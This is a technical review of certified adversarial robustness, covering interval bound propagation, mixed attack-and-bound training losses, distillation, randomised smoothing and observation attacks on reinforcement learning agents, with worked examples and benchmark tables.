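Training with IBP, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network on both data sets. The reason must be how well gradient descent can optimise each bound, because a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with a tighter relaxation such as hBox. hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies. Jovanović and colleagues propose two properties that matter besides tightness.

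One property is continuity, which means that a small change in the weights changes the bound only slightly. Suppose a neuron outputs z + 1, where z = ReLU(x + w), the input x lies between −1 and 1, and w is a trainable weight. The lowest possible output is 1 for any w up to 1. When w is slightly below zero, CROWN uses the lower bound z ≥ 0 and proves the correct minimum of 1. When w is slightly above zero, it uses z ≥ x + w instead, and the proved minimum falls to w, which is almost 0. A tiny weight update can therefore change the bound by almost 1, and the gradient before the update doesn't reflect this jump. IBP proves the correct minimum on both sides of zero. hBox has similar jumps wherever a ReLU changes from unstable to stable.

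The other property is sensitivity, or how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With IBP, the output limits are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. With DeepZ, the slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of limits that depend on those weights, and later layers multiply and add such ratios. The bound becomes a ratio of polynomials, whose degree may reach 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima. In one test, Jovanović and colleagues used gradient steps to raise the proved lower limit of an output neuron. DeepZ gave a tighter bound than IBP all along the search line, but the search with DeepZ stopped at a local maximum, while the search with IBP reached a higher value.

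The best evidence that continuity matters comes from a controlled experiment that loosened IBP. One version widened every interval by a fixed amount ω at each end before each ReLU. Other versions widened the intervals less, and so were strictly tighter, but by amounts that jumped as the weights changed. At ω = 1, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. The tighter version with the fewest jumps certified 81.8%, and the one with the most jumps only 57.0%. At ω = 0.01, all versions certified between 85% and 87%. Tighter intervals therefore helped despite a few jumps, but not when there were many.

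The evidence on sensitivity is weaker, because Jovanović and colleagues ran no comparable experiment for it and the degrees they give are worst-case limits. The two faults also don't predict how the methods rank. CROWN-IBP has both but beat hBox, which has one, on CIFAR-10, and it narrowly beat IBP on one network for classifying pictures of clothes (41.1% against 40.4%). Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but improving one property usually damaged another, and no repaired version outperformed IBP.

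Mao and colleagues found that IBP training makes a network's intervals tighter and that other training methods do not (cited in Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*). This agrees with the solver comparison of Gowal and colleagues. A bound's tightness on an ordinary network is a poor guide to its value in training, because training changes the network to suit the bound.

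### Accuracy and its price

Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with PGD training and with the faster version of Wong and Kolter's method. Each row of the table gives the best network they trained for that setting. They measured robust accuracy under a 200-step PGD attack with ten restarts, and certified accuracy with the solver, which could not certify the PGD-trained networks in the time allowed.

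| Data set and ε | Training | Clean | Robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | PGD | 99.3% | 96.3% | – |
| | Convex relaxation | 86.5% | 73.8% | 73.1% |
| | IBP | 98.3% | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 84.5% | 58.0% | – |
| | Convex relaxation | 64.0% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| | IBP | 70.2% | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 79.7% | 24.1% | – |
| | Convex relaxation | 29.0% | 21.9% | 20.8% |
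| | IBP | 49.5% | 34.8% | 32.0% |

On MNIST, training for a guarantee lowers clean accuracy by about one point. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the IBP network misclassifies half of the unmodified images, while an ordinary network of the same family gets 83.3% right. IBP beats PGD training in robust accuracy there only on these fairly small networks, since the wide PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept about 46% accuracy under PGD attack. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports in a footnote, from correspondence with Gowal and colleagues, that the IBP network also needed a PGD loss during training to reach 32.0% certified accuracy. Without that loss, it reached 27.1%.

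Most of this gap would remain even with a better verifier, because PGD already fools the 8/255 network on all but 34.8% of images, which leaves at most 2.8 points between the proved figure and the true one. The network is less accurate because the upper-bound loss regularises it too strongly. Every weight adds its absolute value to a radius, even when another weight would cancel its effect, so training favours small weights and few connections. Gowal and colleagues found that most of the weights in their networks' first-layer filters were close to zero, and concluded that IBP strongly limits a network's capacity. The limit seems to come from training rather than from the intervals themselves. Jovanović and colleagues point to a theorem by Baader and colleagues that networks certifiable with IBP can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

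Poor tuning explains part of the loss in accuracy. Settings such as κ control the balance between clean and certified accuracy, and most papers report results for only one balance. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* describes an automatic search over all the settings together. For most methods, the search found networks with higher clean and certified accuracy than the published ones. The paper also found that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger ε.

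Larger networks have more capacity, but they also make the intervals wider, and the tighter relaxations need more computation. Gowal and colleagues could not train a network with more than 1.2 million weights using the convex relaxation, while IBP handled 17 million. In tests by Jovanović and colleagues, CROWN ran out of memory on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10. IBP also produced the first network with a meaningful certificate on ImageNet, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. Its certified accuracy at ε = 1/255 was 6.1%. Its clean accuracy was 16.0%, compared with 51.2% after ordinary training. Random guessing among the thousand classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

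### Approximate upper bounds

The methods so far bound a network layer by layer, and their errors accumulate. Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, treat the network as a whole instead. Their approximate robust upper bound (aRUB) assumes that the network is linear near the clean image. For each wrong class k, it takes the amount by which that class's score exceeds the correct class's score and adds the most that an attacker could gain if the gradient stayed the same:

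dₖ(x) + ε · (sum of the absolute values of the gradient of dₖ at x).

Here dₖ is the difference between the two scores. Cross-entropy then combines the results for all classes. This calculation lets the attacker use a different perturbation against each class, so the combined loss tends to be too high, which often offsets the error from the linear assumption.

The aRUB loss can fall below the true worst-case loss, so it is not a certificate. If the clean input of the two-ReLU network moves from 0 to 0.1, the gradient there is zero and aRUB gives a loss of 0.20, but the true worst-case loss, at x = −0.9, is 0.44. Bertsimas and colleagues compared aRUB with PGD on networks trained on 46 tabular data sets. The aRUB loss was at least as high as the loss PGD found in 99% of cases at ε = 0.01, but in only 86% at ε = 0.3. These percentages can overstate how often aRUB bounds the worst-case loss,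 because PGD's loss is only a lower bound on it.

The second method, RUB, is a true upper bound for attackers who can change the pixels by a limited total amount. It splits the network into convex and concave parts, then checks only the cases where the attacker puts the whole change into a single pixel value, up or down. A CIFAR-10 image has 6,144 such cases, so the proof needs a lot of memory.

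## Combining attacks with certificates

Most of the best certified ReLU networks now come from losses that lie between the lower-bound loss of PGD training and the upper-bound loss of IBP. These losses combine an attack with an interval bound, and one coefficient sets their relative weight. They are generally not upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a verifier must prove robustness after training.

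### A small box around the attack

Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, introduced SABR, short for small adversarial bounding regions. IBP starts from the whole perturbation set, but SABR starts from a much smaller box, placed where the attack did most damage. For each training image, it works as follows:

1. Set the radius of the small box to τ = λε, where λ is between 0 and 1.
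2. Run PGD over the whole perturbation set and keep the point with the highest loss.
3. If necessary, move that point until every pixel is within ε − τ of its clean value, so that the small box around it fits inside the perturbation set.
4. Pass the small box through the network with IBP and compute the loss from the resulting limits.

Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels and λ is 0.25, so τ is 2. If PGD moves a pixel from 100 to 108, step 3 moves it back to 106, and the box runs from 104 to 108. With λ = 0 the method is PGD training, and with λ = 1 it is IBP.

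In the two-ReLU network from the first section, the true worst margin is 0.5, at x = −1, but IBP over the range from −1 to 1 gives a lower bound of only −0.5. If PGD reaches x = −1 and λ is 0.25, the small box runs from −1 to −0.5. ReLU(x) is zero throughout that box, so IBP gives exactly 0.5. But if PGD stops at x = 0.5, the box runs from 0.25 to 0.75 and the computed margin is 1.0, which is too high. The SABR loss can therefore be higher or lower than the worst-case loss.

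Small boxes help because interval widths compound from layer to layer. Müller and colleagues found that most linear and convolutional layers widen intervals by a factor of 10 to 100. ReLUs narrow them, and they narrow small intervals by a larger fraction. Most ReLUs in a trained network receive negative inputs and output zero. A narrow interval around a negative input usually stays below zero, so the ReLU maps all of it to zero, while a wide interval can extend above zero, and the ReLU keeps the positive part. Müller and colleagues prove that, when negative inputs are more common than positive ones, halving the input intervals more than halves the average output interval.

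Training on smaller intervals also conflicts less with accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the gradient of the SABR loss (with λ = 0.05) had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with the gradient of the clean loss, compared with 0.56 for a network trained with IBP.

### One coefficient from attack to bound

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, showed that the small box is not essential. They call a family of losses expressive if a coefficient α raises the loss continuously from the lower-bound loss, at α = 0, to the upper-bound loss, at α = 1. SABR qualifies, with λ as the coefficient. They also built three simpler examples. Let m_att be the margin at the attacked image and m_IBP the margin that IBP proves, and let L_att and L_IBP be the corresponding losses. Then

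CC-IBP = L((1 − α) · m_att + α · m_IBP),

MTL-IBP = (1 − α) · L_att + α · L_IBP,

Exp-IBP = L_att^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α.

CC-IBP mixes the margins (one for each wrong class) before computing the loss, MTL-IBP mixes the losses, and Exp-IBP mixes the logarithms of the losses. In the two-ReLU network with PGD stuck at x = 0.5, m_att is 1.5 and m_IBP is −0.5, which gives these values:

| α | CC-IBP | MTL-IBP | Exp-IBP |
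|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.47, which the CC-IBP loss happens to match at α = 0.5. De Palma and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never below the other two losses.

The best α depends on ε. The CIFAR-10 experiments used 0.5 in all three losses at 8/255. At 2/255, they used 0.01 for CC-IBP, 0.004 for MTL-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP. A verifier can tolerate looser interval bounds at small ε, so training can give those bounds less weight. In most of the experiments, the attack was a single gradient step from a random start. Single-step attacks are risky in ordinary adversarial training because the network may learn to mask its gradients, but masking cannot inflate the certified accuracy that a verifier computes afterwards.

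Müller and colleagues attributed SABR's success partly to its precise estimate of the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this explanation by using a verifier to compute a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss for 100 held-out images. The training losses closest to this bound did not produce the networks with the best balance of clean and robust performance. At 2/255, the losses that produced those networks were above the bound, which shows that a more accurate estimate does not always train a better network. At 8/255, they were below the bound, but this result is less clear because the bound may itself be above the true loss.

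### Checking the network by branch and bound

Interval bounds prove little about networks trained this way. Müller and colleagues trained networks with different values of λ and certified each with several verifiers. At λ = 1, interval bounds did almost as well as the strongest verifier. As λ fell, certified accuracy with interval bounds dropped quickly. With the strongest verifier, it rose at first because the networks became more accurate, and dropped only when λ was very small. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* reports a similar gap for the published MTL-IBP network at 2/255, with a certified accuracy of 51.4% using bounds that are quick to compute and 63.2% using a full search. At 8/255, the full search raises certified accuracy by less than a percentage point.

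The full search is called branch and bound. The verifier first tries bounds that are quick to compute on the whole perturbation set. If they do not prove a positive margin, it picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem into two cases, one where the ReLU's input is at least zero and one where it is at most zero. The ReLU is linear in each case, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier then bounds both cases and splits any that remain undecided. If it proves a positive margin in every case, the network is robust at that image. The verifier also runs attacks during the search, and stops if one succeeds, because that shows the network is not robust at that image.

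Each split can double the number of cases, so the number of unstable ReLUs largely determines whether the search finishes. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that intervals left 1.2% of ReLUs unstable in a network trained with IBP, 3.7% in one trained with SABR and 65.5% in one trained with PGD. For every 1,000 ReLUs, that means up to about 2¹², 2³⁷ and 2⁶⁵⁵ cases. Verifiers rarely need to check them all, but the difference explains why certifying PGD-trained networks takes so long. Verifiers can still handle SABR networks, even though these have three times as many unstable ReLUs as IBP networks. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) likewise concludes that the very tight intervals IBP produces are generally unnecessary for robustness.

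### A common benchmark

Published comparisons of these methods are unreliable because researchers used different verifiers, time limits and amounts of tuning. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) puts the methods into one code base with the same seven-layer convolutional network and verifier, tunes each method systematically, and corrects mistakes in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results. EDAC is a newer form of adversarial training, and STAPS combines SABR's small box with a second attack inside the network.

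| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Robust, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Robust, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 | 78.7% | 35.9% | about 0 |
| EDAC | 89.2% | 72.4% | about 0 | 79.0% | 42.5% | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5% | 56.1% | 56.0% | 48.5% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| SABR | 77.9% | 65.6% | 63.6% | 52.7% | 36.1% | 35.3% |
| STAPS | 77.1% | 66.1% | 64.2% | 51.5% | 35.5% | 35.1% |
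| MTL-IBP | 78.8% | 67.7% | 64.4% | 54.3% | 36.0% | 35.4% |

At 2/255, MTL-IBP beats IBP by 11 points in clean accuracy and 8 in certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gains 6 points of clean accuracy and almost no certified accuracy. MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy at 2/255 was more than 10 points in the original publications, but it shrank because better tuning helped IBP, the older method, more.

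The zeros for PGD and EDAC come from only ten images, none of which the verifier could certify within 1,000 seconds. De Palma later tested similar PGD-trained networks on 500 images and certified 1.2% of the images at 2/255 and none at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the figure was 17.4% at 1/255.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Even a network that no verifier can certify may help to train a certifiable one. In knowledge distillation, one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). De Palma's 2026 method, CC-Dist, uses a PGD-trained teacher with the same architecture as the student. It trains the student on the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty for the distance between the two networks' features, the inputs to the last layer.

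The penalty follows the same pattern as the loss. For each of the student's features, CC-Dist averages the value on the attacked image with the lower and upper limits from IBP, giving the limits weight α and the attacked value weight 1 − α. The two averages form an interval, and the penalty is the squared distance from the teacher's feature on the clean image to the farther end of that interval, summed over all features. At α = 0 it compares the teacher's features with the student's features under attack, and at α = 1 it bounds the largest possible difference under any allowed perturbation.

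Over six runs at 2/255, distillation raised average clean accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one percentage point, but the change in certified accuracy was within the margin of error. Distilling from ordinarily trained teachers gave worse results, so the teacher's robustness matters even though that robustness can't be proven.

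Melis and colleagues distil the teacher's answers instead of its features. Their loss, AD-CERT, is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the clean image, student on the attacked image) + α · L_IBP.

KL is the measure of difference between class probabilities that TRADES also uses. The teacher may help by giving the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.90 to "cat" and 0.05 to "dog", the student matches that ratio when its score for "cat" is ln(0.90/0.05), or about 2.9, above its score for "dog". With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling however large the gap grows. AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.1% at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255.

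Melis and colleagues also compared AD-CERT and CC-Dist using the same teacher, code and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT had a certified accuracy of 65.2% and CC-Dist 59.8%, though CC-Dist had the higher clean accuracy (81.0% against 79.2%). But they ran CC-Dist with settings tuned for AD-CERT, and it scored more than four points higher in De Palma's own experiments. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

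### How much of the progress is tuning

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* automatically searched 300 configurations for each method on each benchmark and kept those that no other configuration beat on both clean and certified accuracy. The table compares some of the retuned results with those of CTBench and the two distillation methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

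| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP in CTBench | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% | 39.8% / 30.7% |
| SABR, retuned | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 42.1% / 27.4% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.4% | 55.2% / 35.1% | 43.9% / 27.6% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

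On CIFAR-10, properly tuned SABR (2022) does about as well as CC-Dist. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has the highest certified accuracy without any teacher. The comparison somewhat favours the retuned methods, because their figures come from the best of many single runs, while those for CC-Dist are averages. The gains from distillation and better tuning might also add up, but none of these papers tested the combination.

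The search also improved older methods. At 2/255, it raised CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy from 71.5% to 76.8% and its certified accuracy from 54.0% to 59.9%. Part of the gain came from restoring the gradual shift from the clean loss to the upper-bound loss, a step that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary.

A more basic problem is that researchers in this field usually choose their settings on the test images. The search did the same to keep its results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with a fifth of the training images held out for tuning. At 2/255, every method did worse. Most published certified accuracies, including those in the tables above, are therefore probably a little too high.

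Verification is also slow. Checking the best MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours, and the same configurations still performed best. The paper therefore recommends developing networks that fast verifiers can certify, rather than giving verifiers more time.

### Certified and robust accuracy at the same ε

In CTBench, where all networks have the same architecture, MTL-IBP's certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.4%, almost the same as the PGD-trained network's 35.9% under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 24 points lower. At 2/255, MTL-IBP is 8 points below the PGD-trained network in robustness and 10 points below it in clean accuracy.

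Better adversarial training widens the gap. EDAC reaches 42.5% accuracy under attack at 8/255 with the same small network. The best networks on RobustBench reach about 75%, but they have far more weights, and some are trained on millions of generated images. The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 that Melis and colleagues list is 40.4%, from SortNet. SortNet is an unusual architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a prediction is provably robust, without any search, if its class leads every other class by more than 2ε. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.9%, which is lower than the mixed losses.

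A stronger verifier would barely help the mixed methods at 8/255. Attacks fail against the MTL-IBP network on 36.0% of images, only 0.6 points more than the share already certified. The true share of robust images is much less certain for the PGD-trained network. It could be anywhere from about zero to 35.9%, though the long record of failed attacks suggests that it is near the top of that range.

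The gap is wider on large photographs. CC-Dist certifies 14.1% of ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels at ε = 1/255, more than twice the 6.1% that IBP reached in 2018. Attack-trained networks classify up to 62% of full-size pictures correctly under attack at ε = 4/255.

### Certificates from noisy copies

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size or design because it doesn't need to bound their layers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method makes many copies of an image, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, and classifies the copies with an ordinary network. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. The certificate covers every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below a radius R.

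To derive R, let p be the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy of an image x as "cat". An attacker who adds δ to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. The network's output at each point stays the same, but points ahead of the cloud, in the direction of δ, become more likely and points behind it less likely. The worst network for the defender is therefore one that outputs "cat" at exactly the points furthest behind. These points form a half-space with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, no other region with the same p loses more probability when the cloud moves.

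Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary bell curve with standard deviation σ. A half-space that contains a share p of the cloud has its boundary at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The attacker moves the centre towards this boundary by the length of δ. "Cat" keeps its majority until the centre crosses the boundary, so

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

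If p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B is the probability of the second most common, a similar argument gives the general formula R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates a cautious lower limit from the copies. Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixels from 0 to 1, and the network classifies 8,500 of 10,000 copies as "cat". With 99.9% confidence, p is at least about 0.84. Since Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 0.99, R is about 0.50. Even if the network classified all 10,000 as "cat", the lower limit on p would be 0.9993 and R would be only 1.6. A larger radius needs either far more copies or more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise.

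This radius is not directly comparable with the ε of earlier sections. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and shifting all of them by s gives a perturbation of length s√3072, or about 55s. A radius of 0.50 therefore covers every attack that shifts each value by up to about 2.3/255. Covering shifts of up to 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74, more than the maximum in the example.

The network has to recognise noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on images with added noise. In early experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, training with noise had done almost nothing against adversarial perturbations. In smoothing, however, the guarantee comes from the vote over many noisy copies of the image, and training only makes that vote more decisive. On full-size ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5.

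Salman and colleagues (2019) added PGD in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. Attacking the network on a single noisy copy would produce a perturbation suited to that particular noise. Their attack targets the average instead. It draws m noise patterns η₁ to η_m and uses gradient steps to find the δ, within a chosen Euclidean length, that maximises

−ln((1/m) · sum over i of p_y(x + δ + ηᵢ)),

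where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. The network then trains on the noisy copies of the attacked image. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. The method of certification did not change. A weak attack during training may lead to smaller radii, but it cannot make a certificate false.

If a denoising model first removes noise from the input, the classifier needs no special training. The proof treats the network as a black box, so it also applies to a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. Salman, Sun and colleagues proposed this combination in *Denoised Smoothing* (2020). In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser and certified 71% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 without training anything new.

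*Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) notes that classifying so many copies is easy to spread over many processors and needs only enough memory for the network itself, whereas interval methods typically need a single pass but much more memory. Unlike interval certificates, each smoothing certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, which the user sets in advance.

### Whether certificates amount to security

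Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates do not yet make a model secure and may even mislead people who rely on them. A certificate guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same within some distance of the input. The answer can still be wrong, since a classifier that gives every image the same label would earn a certificate everywhere. The input may also have been tampered with already. If an attacker has altered an image of a cat so that the model labels it "dog", the altered image may have its own certificate for "dog".

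That last objection is weaker when the attacker's limit is known. Suppose an attacker can move an image by at most 0.5 and the image that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6. The original image is then inside the certified region, so the attack did not change the classifier's answer. An altered image can have a certificate for the wrong class only if its radius is smaller than the distance the attacker moved it. Cullen and colleagues grant that the answer stays constant under attacks within the certified limit. Their objection applies when the attacker may exceed that limit, and a company that puts a classifier online seldom knows how far an attacker will go.

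Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can help attackers, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. An attacker who knows an image's certified radius can skip the images within it. Hiding the certificates protects less against someone who has the network's weights, since that person can compute the certificates too.

The choice of perturbation set is a harder problem for defenders of certificates. An attacker may rotate the image, or make a change that is small by a different measure from the one in the proof. For example, on a full-size ImageNet picture, with about 150,000 pixel values, the smoothing radius of 0.50 guarantees protection against uniform shifts of only about 0.33/255. Many certified radii are also too small to cover all the changes that people cannot see.

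Cullen and colleagues agree that partial protection is still an improvement, but expect the word "guarantee" to make users careless about other defences. They also consider the objection that this concern is premature because certification is still basic research for technical users, and answer that even those users need a clear account of its limits. The paper offers no study of users to support these arguments about how people will behave.

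A stronger reply is that many defences passed their designers' attack-based tests and later failed against adaptive attacks. An interval certificate cannot fail in this way, because it covers every attack within the perturbation set, including those that nobody has invented. Certified accuracy is therefore a sound measure of progress on a fixed problem, but the certificate protects a deployed system only if real attackers stay within the set.

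## What the worst case means for an agent that acts over time

A classifier gives one answer per image. An agent's action affects what it sees next, so an attacker can alter every observation in an episode and let the mistakes add up. The worst-case objective is therefore about the return of the whole episode:

maximise over policies π the minimum, over adversaries ν, of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

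In an observation attack, the adversary uses a rule ν to replace each true state s with a state ν(s) from the perturbation set B(s), which usually contains every state within ε of s. The agent chooses its action after seeing ν(s), but the reward and the next state depend on the true s. As in classification, the adversary knows the policy and chooses its attack after the policy is fixed.

Agents maximise return while classifiers minimise loss, so the roles of the upper and lower bounds are reversed. The natural return is what an agent collects without an attacker, and the robust return is what it collects under a stated attack. The robust return is an upper bound on the worst-case return, because a better attack might lower it further. A guarantee requires a proved lower bound on return, just as a guarantee in classification requires a proved upper bound on loss.

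### What an attacker may alter

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to attack trained policies with adversarial examples, in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained agents on four Atari games, using DQN and two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, and applied FGSM to the agents' input images. FGSM needs a correct label, which a game does not supply, so they used the action the policy rated highest. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the score by half or more. That change is a quarter of one brightness level, and rounding the image to 256 levels would erase it, so the attacker would have to change the numbers inside the agent's software. A different attack changed a few pixels by a lot. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball.

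These attacks try to change the agent's current action, which does not always lower the return. In Pong, for example, a wrong move matters little while the ball is flying away. Unlike an attacker of an image classifier, an attacker of an agent can choose when to attack. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used the agent's estimate of its future reward to time attacks, which was more efficient than perturbing every frame.

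*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes attacks on the state, the observation, the action and the reward. Against a robot, an attacker could push it to another place, alter its camera image, override its motor commands or falsify its reward signal. False rewards do the most harm during training, when the agent learns from them. Other researchers let the attacker change the environment's dynamics, such as the friction of the floor, or play against the agent as an opponent who makes only legal moves. Observation attacks are the closest counterpart to adversarial images, and most work on robust training for agents deals with them.

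### How small failure rates compound

Suppose that one wrong action is fatal and that the agent resists the attack at each step with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps. It survives 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 1,000 steps with probability 0.004%. To survive 1,000 steps nine times out of ten, it would need a per-step probability of about 0.9999. The best CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks on about 75% of images. At that rate, the agent would survive ten steps 6% of the time.

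Most tasks are more forgiving than this. Agents can usually recover from one wrong action, and successive frames are so similar that failures tend to cluster, so more episodes have none. But an attacker can wait for a moment when the policy is weak, or steer the agent towards one.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Huan Zhang and colleagues (2020) present the standard theory of observation attacks in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of an environment, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. They then add an adversary ν and its perturbation sets B(s) to form a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP).

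Sensor noise also makes an agent's observations differ from the true state, but it does not depend on the agent's policy. The worst-case adversary changes with the policy, as Han, Su and colleagues (2022) point out in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* Models of noisy observation therefore do not cover such an adversary.

For a fixed policy, let V(s) be the expected return from state s under the strongest attack. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that may follow it:

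V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the sum over actions a of π(a|ŝ) · (r(s, a) + γ · expected V(s′)).

The policy receives ŝ and takes action a with probability π(a|ŝ), while the reward and the next state s′ depend on the true s. The attacker picks the ŝ that minimizes the total of present and future reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution, and that applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess for V converges to that solution.

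Finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, with the agent as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's state is s, its action is the choice of the agent's observation ŝ, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. The next state depends only on s and ŝ, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. With finitely many states and actions, it always has an optimal policy that needs neither memory nor randomness, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can search for it. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains agents against adversaries learned this way.

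McMahan and colleagues extend this result to any combination of their four kinds of attack by splitting each time step into four steps, one for each thing the attacker may alter. They prove that the attacker can compute an optimal attack in time polynomial in the number of states, observations, actions and rewards. This helps little in practice for games with image inputs, which have far too many possible observations to list, so a real attacker has to approximate the optimum. The Atari agents of Huang and colleagues, for example, saw four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 pixels with 256 possible levels each.

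Zhang and colleagues also bound how much return an attack can cost. Let D be the largest change that any allowed perturbation can make to the policy's action probabilities (measured by total variation distance), and let R be the largest absolute reward. The lost return is at most

2 · (1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R · D.

A policy that responds smoothly to its observations therefore loses little, which is why the training methods SA-DQN and SA-PPO include the penalty. But the bound is very loose as a guarantee. If γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return can exceed 100, but the factor in front of D is about 19,800. The bound is then informative only if no perturbation shifts the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point.

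Zhang and colleagues consider it infeasible to certify an agent's return under attack for most tasks. A proof would have to cover every state an attack could lead to, but the trainer can usually only run the environment and has no formula for it. One exception is when the environment is deterministic and a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the agent's action at any step of an unattacked episode. An attack then cannot alter the episode, so the natural return is guaranteed.

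### A task with no best memoryless policy

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions always has a memoryless policy that is best from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to show that such a policy may not exist under attack. In each state, the agent can stay or move to the next state (1 to 2, 2 to 3, or 3 to 1). It earns a reward of 1 for moving from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

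Without an attacker, the agent should move on from state 1 and then stay in state 2 forever. An attacker can make this policy take the wrong action at every step by showing the agent state 2 whenever it is in state 1, and state 1 whenever it is anywhere else. The table gives the expected return of this and several other policies. The last four do not depend on the observed state, so the attack does not affect them.

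| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary optimum, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary optimum, under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Move on with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on with probability 0.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

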